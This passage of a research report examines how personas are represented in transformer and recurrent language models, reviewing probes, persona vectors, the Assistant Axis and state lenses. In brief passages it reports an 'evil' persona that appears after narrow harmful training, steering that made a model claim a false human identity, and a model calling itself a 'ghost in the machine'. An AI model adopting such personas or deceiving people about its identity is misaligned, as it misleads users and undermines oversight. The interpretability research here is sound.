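One prompt would settle nothing, and the model has to be good enough to do both jobs. RWKV-7 0.1B probably isn't.

### Controls for text and architecture

The simplest control for wording replaces each state with a list of how often each word appears in its prompt, then computes the same silhouette score and nearest-neighbour share. If word counts group the prompts as well as the states do, wording alone could explain the clusters. Sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model trained to represent the meaning of a text, are a stricter comparison because they also capture synonyms and topic. States could group less clearly than embeddings and still hold roles, since they have to carry other information too. A more useful test is whether,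 among pairs of prompts with equally similar texts, the states are closer when both prompts have the same role.

Combining every role with every sentence template and topic removes the link between wording and role. Four roles, five templates and five topics make 100 prompts. For each prompt's hidden state, the test finds the nearest state among prompts with a different template and a different topic. Only a quarter of those candidates share the prompt's role, so if the nearest state shares it much more than 25% of the time, the match could not come from a shared template or topic. The name of the role would still be a shared word unless some prompts used a description instead.

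An untrained baseline needs more than one set of random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on the transformer BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, and focused on the trained model's margin over those copies. In a test of spatial information, the margin was small but about 25 standard deviations beyond what random weights produced. Training can therefore have a small but very reliable effect, and both its size and its reliability are worth reporting.

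An above-chance score doesn't show that training produced the clusters, because a network with random weights can also score above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three transformers for dimensions with a recognisable meaning, then repeated the search with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the scores fell from 0.76–0.84 to 0.60–0.68. The paper attributes the remaining above-chance scores to similar input vectors passing through random projections, much as in the fading sum. For persona states, it would help to run one baseline with all weights random and another that keeps the trained word vectors. The difference between them would show how much of the grouping comes from those vectors.

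Ending every sequence with the same sentence makes the most recent words identical, but it may not change how clustered the states appear. In the one-number example, giving every sequence the same $n$ final inputs multiplies all the differences between states by $0.4^n$. Because they all shrink by the same factor, the silhouette score stays at 0.74. The shared sentence helps when parts of the state fade at different speeds. After 20 shared tokens, a part whose differences are multiplied by 0.4 at each token keeps about a hundred-millionth of them, while a part with a factor of 0.99 keeps 82%. Groups that survive must then lie in the slower parts. They could still be topic groups of the kind an untrained network produces, so the untrained baseline is still needed.

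### Control tasks for probes

Probes need their own control because a flexible classifier can memorise labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model built from LSTMs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

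| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural-network probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise. The same problem could affect comparisons between the recurrent states of different layers.

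The equivalent test for personas takes, say, 40 roles in four categories and shuffles which roles belong to which category. The probe is trained on some prompts for each role and tested on others. If it learns the shuffled categories almost as well as the real ones, it is identifying the 40 roles individually, and its accuracy is not evidence that the hidden state groups them into the four categories.

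The control task has to assign random labels to roles rather than to single prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". But if every prompt had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new prompts, so every probe would appear selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, changing the weights should have made no difference. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too flexible,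 or that the state makes individual roles unusually easy to recognise. Running the control on the untrained model as well would help to distinguish these two explanations.

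## What shape do personas take in models where they have been mapped?

Researchers have mapped personas in far more detail in transformers than in recurrent models, nearly always by reading the residual stream. Their maps suggest that personas can lie along straight axes, on which roles differ by degree, or on curved surfaces, rather than in clusters. A search for clusters in recurrent states could easily miss both shapes.

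### A persona as a direction

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find one for traits such as evil and sycophancy (insincere flattery). A program takes a description of the trait and generates prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it. The persona vector is the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that don't.

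*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives an explicit formula, which it applies to altruism in a 7-billion-parameter transformer. A second language model judges each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. The calculation uses only the pairs in which the altruistic response scores at least 50 and the other scores less. If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the average activations over the tokens of the two responses in pair $i$, and $S$ is the set of pairs that pass, the persona vector is

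$$v = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} (P_i - N_i)$$

The judge ties the vector to what the model did, whereas Xiao's labels came from the prompts alone. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as a behavioural disposition and measures it by scoring responses.

Anthropic tested the vectors by steering the model with them. Adding the "evil" vector to the model's activations made it start to write about unethical acts, so the direction has a causal effect on the output. But a persona vector isn't evidence of clusters, because it is the difference between two averages, and any two sets of points have such a difference. For the two rows of points on squared paper, the vector from the average of group A to the average of group B is $(0, 1)$. Position along this vector identifies the group of every point, although the groups are not clustered.

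### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped hundreds of characters at once in three transformers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

1. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
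3. A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (in which the model still identifies as an AI) and none. They discarded the last kind, and also any set of fewer than ten responses.
4. They averaged the residual stream at the middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses. A role could produce two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463.
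5. They subtracted the overall average and ran PCA.

Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors, depending on the model. The first component had characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components differed more between models. The second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

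When the models answered as the default Assistant, their average activation lay only 3% of the range from one end of the first component, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71.

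To test whether the axis causally affects behaviour, the researchers chose 50 roles that the models usually play while still identifying as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on the role fully. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its own, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose whatever the role, so the far end of the axis seems to have a distinct character.

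*Many Are My Names* (2026) adds a useful control for experiments of this kind. A direction can shift activations along an axis simply because it is similar to that axis, so the control uses random directions to estimate how much movement that similarity alone would cause.

### How much of this is the persona?

The persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations over 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Clusters based on the full activations would therefore mostly reflect differences that have little to do with persona.

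Averaging 1,200 responses removes much of that other variation, which helps in finding axes but hides how much single responses overlap. Suppose two roles differ by 1 unit along some direction, while single responses vary around their role's average with a standard deviation of 5. A boundary halfway between the roles would put only 54% of single responses on the correct side. The average of 1,200 independent responses has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the same boundary would almost always put it on the correct side. Two roles can therefore look distinct on the map even if a single response gives little indication of which role it came from.

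The map also has at most two points for each role, so it could show whether different roles fall into larger families, but not whether the responses for one role form a cluster.

Of the three models, only Gemma had an openly available base version, meaning the model before any training as an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's responses through this base model, found nearly identical components, and concluded that the components probably come from pretraining. But both models were reading the same text, and a ghost's answers contain different words from a consultant's, so the components could partly reflect the wording of the responses.

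This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the steering results. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With steering, more of the completions described supportive professions, such as therapy and consulting. So the direction has some effect on which character a model writes as, even before the model has learned to be an assistant.

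### An axis of social scale

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, used a similar method to look for differences in social scale between roles. They wrote 75 roles at five levels: individuals, community groups, organisations, national institutions, and heads of state or global bodies. A worried parent is at the first level and the president of the World Bank is at the fifth. They built an axis by subtracting the average of the bottom two levels from the average of the top two.

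In Qwen3-8B, the average positions of the five levels along this axis were 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. The omitted middle level falls between the top two and the bottom two, and the order within each pair is correct. Both results are informative because the way the axis was constructed guarantees only that the top two levels together average higher than the bottom two.

An axis fitted to labels can be misleading when there are so few roles in so many dimensions. When Qin and colleagues shuffled the levels among the roles and rebuilt the axis each time, the real ordering was not significantly better than the shuffled ones. Better evidence comes from a separate set of prompts on eight subjects, such as housing and finance. An axis built from seven subjects put the levels of the eighth in nearly or exactly the right order on average. The axis also pointed in almost the same direction as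 the first principal component (cosine similarity 0.97), which is computed without labels and accounted for 52.6% of the variance among the roles.

Steering had a moderate effect. On questions that invite local answers, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the large-scale end raised a judge's rating from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale. On general policy questions, steering it in the opposite direction made 42.5% of its answers degenerate.

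Both research groups studied Qwen 3 32B, but its first principal component separates the Assistant from fantastical characters in Lu and colleagues' set of roles and follows social scale in Qin and colleagues' set. The leading component therefore depends heavily on which roles the researchers chose. A set chosen to vary in scale will tend to show scale as the main difference. Likewise, a PCA plot of recurrent states from 23 prompts reflects the choice of prompts as much as the model.

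### A curved surface

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that straight lines and ordinary distances between personas often don't make sense, although anyone who places personas along an axis assumes they do. They gave three transformers of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 persona descriptions, including 500 of literary characters. For each persona they asked 40 questions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each response, subtracted the activation recorded with a no-persona prompt, and averaged the results.

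Suppose personas lie along a semicircle of radius 1. The two ends are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the curve. The midpoint of the straight line is the centre of the circle, which is far from every persona. If real personas lie on a curved surface, averaging two of them could produce something that resembles neither.

Xu and colleagues measured distance along the surface by linking each persona to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. A step counts as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. They then tested which distance measures best matched behaviour. Each test item had three personas: a reference, one that behaved much like it and one that behaved very differently, judging by their answers to 150 other questions. A measure passed if it put the similar persona closer to the reference than the different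 one. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Distance (Llama-3.1-8B) | Correct |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, with directions rescaled | 64.3% |
| Shortest route through neighbours | 65.8% |
| Shortest route, with directions rescaled locally | 68.2% |

The other two models ranked these four distances in the same order. Rescaling alone, which does not require curvature, accounts for 2.2 of the 6.1 points gained. Curvature could explain some of the rest, but a route that goes from persona to persona is longer than a straight line even on a flat surface. Xu and colleagues say they validated the method on artificial surfaces with known distances.

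It may be more striking that all four scores are so low. In each item, the dissimilar persona was at least three times as far from the reference in behaviour as the similar one, yet even the best distance measure got almost a third of the items wrong. Distance between averaged activations is only a rough guide to behaviour, even in models that can play the roles.

Professional personas, such as teachers and doctors, formed dense clusters that partly overlapped, while fictional characters were scattered and isolated. This pattern appears in a t-SNE plot, but a measure of the surface's curvature that does not depend on the plot also differed between the two kinds, even when Xu and colleagues compared only regions with similar numbers of personas. Xiao's prompts are nearly all for occupations or computer programs. If recurrent states are organised in a similar way, such prompts are the most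 likely to form clusters, and an experiment limited to them would make states in general look more clustered than they are.

### Clusters, axes or surfaces?

None of these studies settles which shape is right, partly because their main measurements fit more than one. For example, the four components that explain most of the variance in Gemma could come from four gradual traits or from five kinds of role, since five tight clusters that are all equally far apart span four dimensions. Curvature can also raise the number of components. A semicircle has only one direction to move in, but PCA needs two components to describe it. Xu and colleagues estimated that personas vary in 15 to 23 directions locally, but needed 200 to 500 principal components to retain 99% of the variance.

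A clustering test can find clusters where there are none, and it can also miss real structure. If ten points, each representing a role, sat at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 along a line, k-means with two clusters would split them between 5 and 6. The silhouette score would be 0.56, which suggests fairly good clustering, even though the gap between 5 and 6 is no larger than any other. If the same points also varied a great deal in a hundred unrelated directions, the score would fall close to zero, and the test would miss the axis along which the roles are ordered.

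| True shape | What a clustering test could report | What it would miss | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | The right groups, if the number of clusters suits them | Weak groups hidden by other variation | Gaps that remain when new roles are added |
| Axis | Two or more groups cut from a continuous line, or nothing | The order of the roles | Whether in-between roles fall in between |
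| Curved surface | Patches of the surface | Which patches connect | Whether routes through neighbours predict behaviour better than straight lines |

Fitting a projection to labels can also make activations look clustered. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) plotted activations for questions on four topics using linear discriminant analysis, which fits the projection to the topic labels, and found distinct, cohesive groups. The plot is therefore better evidence that the topics are separable than that they are clustered. Even with this projection, some groups overlapped, and the paper concludes that the representations lie in a continuous space.

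Differences in prompt detail can also produce misleading clusters. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) added attributes to persona descriptions step by step and found that richer descriptions moved the personas closer together. If half the prompts in a set were detailed and half were brief, the detailed ones could form a tight group for this reason alone.

### Regions that hold on to a model

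Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask whether the space of personas is a smooth continuum or has regions with natural boundaries. They call the evidence for a low-dimensional space "promising but still limited" because it came from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. They add that this evidence does not establish discrete personas.

They look instead for basins of attraction, which are regions that a model tends to enter and is then hard to move out of. They think there is partial evidence for three: the Assistant, an "evil" persona that can appear after narrow training on harmful data, and a persona that claims to be conscious. They are most confident about the Assistant. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, but a series of ordinary how-to questions gradually brought its activations back to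 the Assistant's range.

A basin differs from a cluster. A ball rolling in a bowl can move all over the bowl without its positions forming a tight group, and points can form a tight group just because similar prompts put them there. Finding a basin therefore requires following the model over time. Lu and colleagues also did this, and one of their results suggests that the basin's pull is limited. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in where the next response would fall on the Assistant Axis. If the model were held firmly in one region, its position should depend less on the latest message, although that message also reflects the conversation so far.

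A test for basins in a linear-recurrent model would need to distinguish attraction towards a persona from ordinary forgetting. The difference between two states of one Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layer cannot grow under identical inputs, so a nudged state could return to its original path just because the layer forgets the nudge.

Prompted roles may not be the right thing to map. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures such as Darwin. When prompted, the model adopted the identity in every test response, but its internal representation of which statements are true changed little. Training it on in-character answers moved its representation of the false beliefs of the figure's era only 5% of the way from "false" to "true". Narrow training of the kind that produces the "evil" persona moved its representation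 of statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities 28% of the way. Beckmann and Butlin accordingly treat roles as shallow profiles on top of a few deeper personas. If they are right, a map of 275 roles may show mostly surface variation.

### What may carry over to recurrent states

No published study seems to have computed persona vectors in Mamba, RWKV or a hybrid model. Lu and colleagues' three models are all dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. The base-model results are a reason to expect something similar in recurrent models, which also learn to predict text written by many kinds of people. But they don't show whether the axes would appear in the recurrent state, the residual stream or both.

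The point at which researchers read the hidden state could matter a great deal. The role maps average the state over a response, while Xiao recorded it at the end of the prompt. Anthropic found that persona vectors were already active before the response began and predicted the trait that followed, which suggests a reading at the end of the prompt can be informative. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reads the last token of a role-play prompt, in a 94-layer transformer. It found that training on insecure code reduced the number of directions in which personas differed.

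Qin and colleagues found that the roles were ordered by social scale about as clearly at the end of the role prompt as during the response. But in Qwen3-8B, the axes computed at these two positions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only 0.16. A researcher using a persona vector computed from responses could therefore miss a persona at the end of a prompt, even when another direction there encodes the same information.

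They also measured how much of the variation along the axis was due to social scale, after controlling for tone and subject. They had the models read the same continuations after every role prompt, so that differences in the wording of responses would not affect the results.

| Model | End of role prompt | During identical continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 15% |

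Some of this drop is inevitable, because the model has not yet read a question at the end of the role prompt, so only the prompt can differ. Xiao's plot could therefore show clear groups even if the persona leaves a much fainter trace once the model is writing.

Transformers have a way to keep a persona that recurrent models lack. Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B in a conversation that drew it towards claiming to be conscious. In one, they kept its activations near the Assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. Its activations while it read the user's messages hardly changed, so the persona did not appear to be active then. In the other, they edited the cached keys and values for the model's own earlier responses. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit and a language model in all ten with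 it. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model partly rebuilds its persona by attending to its own past responses.

A purely recurrent model can use earlier tokens only through its state. While it reads a long message from the user, the state has to carry the persona or whatever the model needs to rebuild it. The state may therefore hold a persona at moments when a transformer's residual stream shows none, which is a good reason to read the state directly. It may also hold the persona in a different form. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that persona directions in two transformers changed sharply after one attention layer and then stayed stable. A model without attention may not have a comparable point.

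Researchers could still copy most of Lu and colleagues' procedure by averaging the recurrent state over the tokens of many responses. Averaging within a response would help less than it does in the residual stream, because each state contains much of the one before it, but averaging over separate responses would work as usual. The judge is harder to reuse because it keeps only responses in which the model plays the role, and RWKV-7 0.1B might produce too few of those to map its personas.

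## What has been read directly out of recurrent states?

Researchers have read several kinds of information directly out of recurrent states, including words, cities, the intermediate results of sums and the item that a question asks about. Their methods identify what a state holds, which a plot of clusters can't do. No one has yet mapped personas in these states.

### Turning a state into words

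The logit lens is the simplest way to translate a model's activations into words. A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The result is often gibberish for early layers, because they may represent a concept along different directions from the last layer. The logit lens also doesn't work on a recurrent state, because the state has a different shape from the residual stream.

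*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with their average effect. A matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, describes how a very small change to each number in an activation changes the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this matrix over a thousand texts keeps the effects that an activation generally has and plays down those that depend on one particular text.

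*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a 34-layer Gemma 3 model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24.

Wang and Reid extended the Jacobian lens to recurrent states. If $s_t$ is one layer's state after token $t$, flattened into a list, the lens computes

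$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J s_t)$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the final residual vectors over the text's tokens, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the matrix that maps vectors to vocabulary scores. Earlier tokens contribute nothing to the derivative because the state can't affect them. The average runs over positions in 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

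Suppose that the state and the final residual stream each have two numbers, and that two texts give the derivatives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \quad J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lens turns the state $(2, 1)$ into $(4, 1)$. If the first number in the result is the score for "Seattle" and the second is the score for "music", "Seattle" ranks first (ignoring the normalisation). The state's second number affected the output in only one of the texts, so averaging halved its weight.

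A state can affect the output through the layer's readout at the current token and through later states. The main version of the lens counts both routes, and a variant counts only the current readout.

The lens works without a preset list of concepts, so it can't memorise labels as a probe can. But it detects only what the model is disposed to output, and it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token.

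### What the lens found in Mamba

Wang and Reid applied the lens to Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, successive versions of the design with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They used six families of prompts, each with a known concept that the model probably needs as an intermediate step. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, that concept could be 21.

For each concept, they took its best rank in the lens's word list at any layer and converted it to a score. A concept that ranks first at some layer earns 1, a best rank of 10 earns about 0.5, and a rank of 100 or worse earns essentially nothing. These are the averages for Mamba-2:

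| Task family | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, best of three lenses | State, Jacobian lens | Scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
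| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 |

When Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens on both the state and the residual stream, the state scored higher on all six families. On order of operations, the state scored 0.795 and the residual stream 0.460, but that gap overstates the difference because other lenses did better on Mamba-2's residual stream. The tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, reached 0.666. The state still scored higher in every family than the residual stream did with the best of the three lenses.

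For the last column, Wang and Reid shuffled the state's numbers into a fixed wrong order before applying the lens. This leaves the size of the state unchanged but breaks the match between its numbers and the lens. Most scores drop sharply, so they depended on where each number sits in the state. The exception is poetry, where the shuffled state still gets half the original score, which was already poor. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, scored only 0.063 on poetry, so models this small may not plan ahead in verse.

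Adding the normalised readouts from the state and the residual stream raised the score on multi-step questions to 0.679, which suggests that each reveals some concepts the other misses. Such a gain doesn't by itself show that the state contributes, because adding a scrambled state to the residual readout also raised the score in four families (from 0.460 to 0.515 on order of operations, for example). On multi-step questions, however, the scrambled state lowered the score to 0.431, so the gain there is better evidence that the state contributes something.

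The state also did better than the residual stream on five of the six families in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in the other. These counts use the best version of the state lens for each family, which slightly favours the state.

### What stays readable as the text goes on

Wang and Reid tracked the concept of Seattle through a prompt that never mentions the city. The prompt asks what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle, and Mamba-2 correctly answers Canada. The state lens at layer 28 ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" is outside the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border", then returns to first place at the final token.

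We would expect this if the recurrent state carries information past tokens where it isn't needed. But Seattle may not be a step in the model's reasoning. The question depends on Washington State, and Seattle may be present only because it is associated with the Space Needle.

Another prompt shows the opposite pattern. When asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, Mamba-2 correctly answers 5. "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never enters the state lens's top 100. The model may compute the month only at the point where it is used, or its states may represent May in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Wang and Reid picked both prompts as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

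Wang and Reid got broader evidence from a test in which the models read lists of 80 words, such as 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. At each point, they counted how many of the words read so far were among the lens's top five at any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the count averaged 7.5 for Mamba-1's states, 6.7 for Mamba-2's and 5.9 for Mamba-3's, compared with about 0.5 for Mamba-2's residual stream.

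The word count depends heavily on the method, so "about seven words" is not the capacity of the state. Reading 23 of Mamba-2's layers gave an average of 3.1 words, and reading 63 gave 6.7, because each extra layer adds five more guesses. A different method, which rebuilds the lens's output from up to 25 word directions, gave 18.6 words for the same model.

Some of the seven may also be correct by chance. After a run of cities, a model gives a high probability to another city, so "Tokyo" could rank high whether or not it has already appeared. Counting the high-ranking cities that were never in the list would show how much this matters.

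In one trial with Mamba-3, the number of readable words was 6, 6, 5 and 9 after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words. Wang and Reid saved only the counts, so it is unknown whether the readable words were the latest ones or had lasted from the start. The difference matters for personas because a persona prompt at the start of a conversation would have to last.

### Splitting a state into features

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features out of many, can find things that have no one-word name. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, adapted them to matrix states. The method approximates a state $S_t$ as

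$$S_t \approx M + \sum_i a_i\, v_i w_i^\top$$

where $M$ is the average state and each product $v_i w_i^\top$ is a learned feature, or atom. Only 32 of the 2,048 coefficients $a_i$ can be active at once.

Young's atoms have the same form as the product $v_t k_t^\top$ that Gated DeltaNet adds to its state at each token, so an atom can replace that product. Each atom takes only 256 numbers to specify. An ordinary autoencoder would flatten the state and allow any pattern of numbers as a feature, which would take 16,384 numbers per feature.

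Young trained the autoencoders on single heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers, using 5,000 passages of web text. The test was as follows:

1. Choose a token where at least one atom is active, and take the most active one.
2. Remove what the model wrote into the state at that token, and insert the atom in its place, scaled by its coefficient.
3. Let the model continue, and measure how far its output probabilities move from the original ones.
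4. Repeat with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and again with a random atom.

The chosen atom disturbed the output less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The measure of disturbance was the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 for the chosen atom, 1.09 for deletion and 2.02 for a random atom. But an atom can disturb the output less than deletion does and still change it a great deal. In layer 1, the median was 2.07 for the chosen atom and 2.82 for deletion.

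The matching shape made almost no difference in this model. In layer 9, an ordinary autoencoder did just as well (91.4% against 91.3%) once Young reduced each of its features to the closest single product.

In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, replacing the model's writes with atoms adapted to their form worked better than deleting those writes at 88.1% of positions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7, the figure was only 45.3%. Xiao's persona plot comes from RWKV-7, so the method has not yet worked on the design where it would be most useful for this report. It also failed in one layer of the larger Qwen3.5-4B, at 48%, although the autoencoder reconstructed those states more accurately. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features can replace the model's own writes.

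The atoms that Young describes respond to quite local features of the text. One is active at delimiters next to the numbers in a list, another on fragments of newly introduced proper nouns, and a third during statements of fact. A persona could easily be missing from such a dictionary, because its effect on the state might be spread over dozens of writes, none of which stands out.

When Young repeated the training from different random starts, fewer than 1% of the dictionary's atoms recurred. The number of atoms that resembled the model's own writes was fairly stable across runs, but a "storyteller" atom found in only one run would be weak evidence.

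### A comparison that did not read the state

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether recurrence changes which concepts a model learns. They compared Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m and concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a close counterpart in Pythia. They discuss the limits of a fixed-size recurrent state, but they applied their autoencoders to the residual streams of both models, not to the recurrent state itself.

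The evidence that the Mamba features have counterparts in Pythia is also weak. For each Mamba feature, the paper searched 32,768 Pythia features for the one with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. It counted a pair as aligned if the similarity was above 0.35, and the highest value for any pair was 0.41. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens reach 0.41 if they share about 58 of them.

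Chance could produce similar values if the features are active often enough. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens are both active on a quarter of them, and at least one is active on three quarters, so their similarity is 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they took their thresholds from the observed values and had no baseline from random pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the two models share most of their concepts, though they may well do so. It also doesn't test how recurrent states are organised.

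### How much structure a state can have

The way a state grows limits what it can hold. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products, such as $v k^\top$, that add up to it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, proved that after $t$ tokens a head with a $d$ by $d$ state satisfies

$$\mathrm{rank}(S_t) \le \min(t, d)$$

The state starts at zero, which has rank 0. At each token, the model multiplies the old state by $A_t$, which can't raise the rank, and adds one outer product, which raises it by at most 1. Sun and colleagues proved this bound for plain linear attention and DeltaNet, but the argument works for any update of the form $S_{t-1}A_t + v_t k_t^\top$, including RWKV-7's.

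After a 20-token prompt, the 64 by 64 state matrix of each RWKV-7 head has a rank of at most 20. A matrix of rank 20 has 20 × (128 − 20) = 2,160 independent parameters, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted matrix. States saved after short prompts are therefore confined to a small part of the state space, whatever the prompts are about. This limit depends on prompt length, which is one way length could affect how states group.

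A prompt's wording also affects the recurrent state. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) shows that the rows of a DeltaNet state are combinations of the keys so far, and its columns are combinations of the values written. Keys in the first layer depend mainly on the tokens, so two prompts that share most of their words have first-layer states built from mostly the same keys.

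In practice, trained models use even less of the space than the limit allows. Nazari and Rusch found that they could often remove half of the key dimensions, and so half of the state, with only a modest loss in prediction. They measure how much of its space a state uses with the effective rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the sizes of the perpendicular parts that make up the matrix. Sun and colleagues use the same term for the number of singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of the biggest. For a state with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the two definitions give 1.03 and 4, so a state can have a high rank by one definition and a low rank by the other.

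Sun and colleagues found two kinds of head, by their own definition, in Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model with 48 layers. In about half of the heads in its linear-attention layers, the rank of the state climbed towards the limit of 128, while in the rest it stayed low. The same heads had high rank throughout a text and across ordinary prose, code and mathematics, although the numbers in the states changed with the topic. A head's rank therefore reveals little about what the model is reading.

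They then removed one kind of head at a time and tested the model on retrieving a fact from a long text. In the Instruct version, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.6% without the high-rank heads and to 46.9% without the low-rank ones. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/32, so each test probably had 32 questions, in which case the drop to 90.6% is a single question. In the Thinking version, removing the high-rank heads cut accuracy from 90.6% to 62.5%, so those heads don't seem redundant.

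The low-rank heads nevertheless mattered more in every test. An ordinary distance between flattened states weights each head by the size of its values, regardless of how much the head matters to the model. If personas mainly affect a few low-rank heads, that distance could hide groups that a head-by-head comparison would reveal.

A state's rank limits how many separate parts it can have, but not how many clusters a set of states can form. For example, rank-1 states could form a thousand tight clusters, each with its own key and value.

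### What a question asks for

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which can look up earlier text directly. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied what the recurrent layers contribute when attention does the lookup. They gave hybrid models a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

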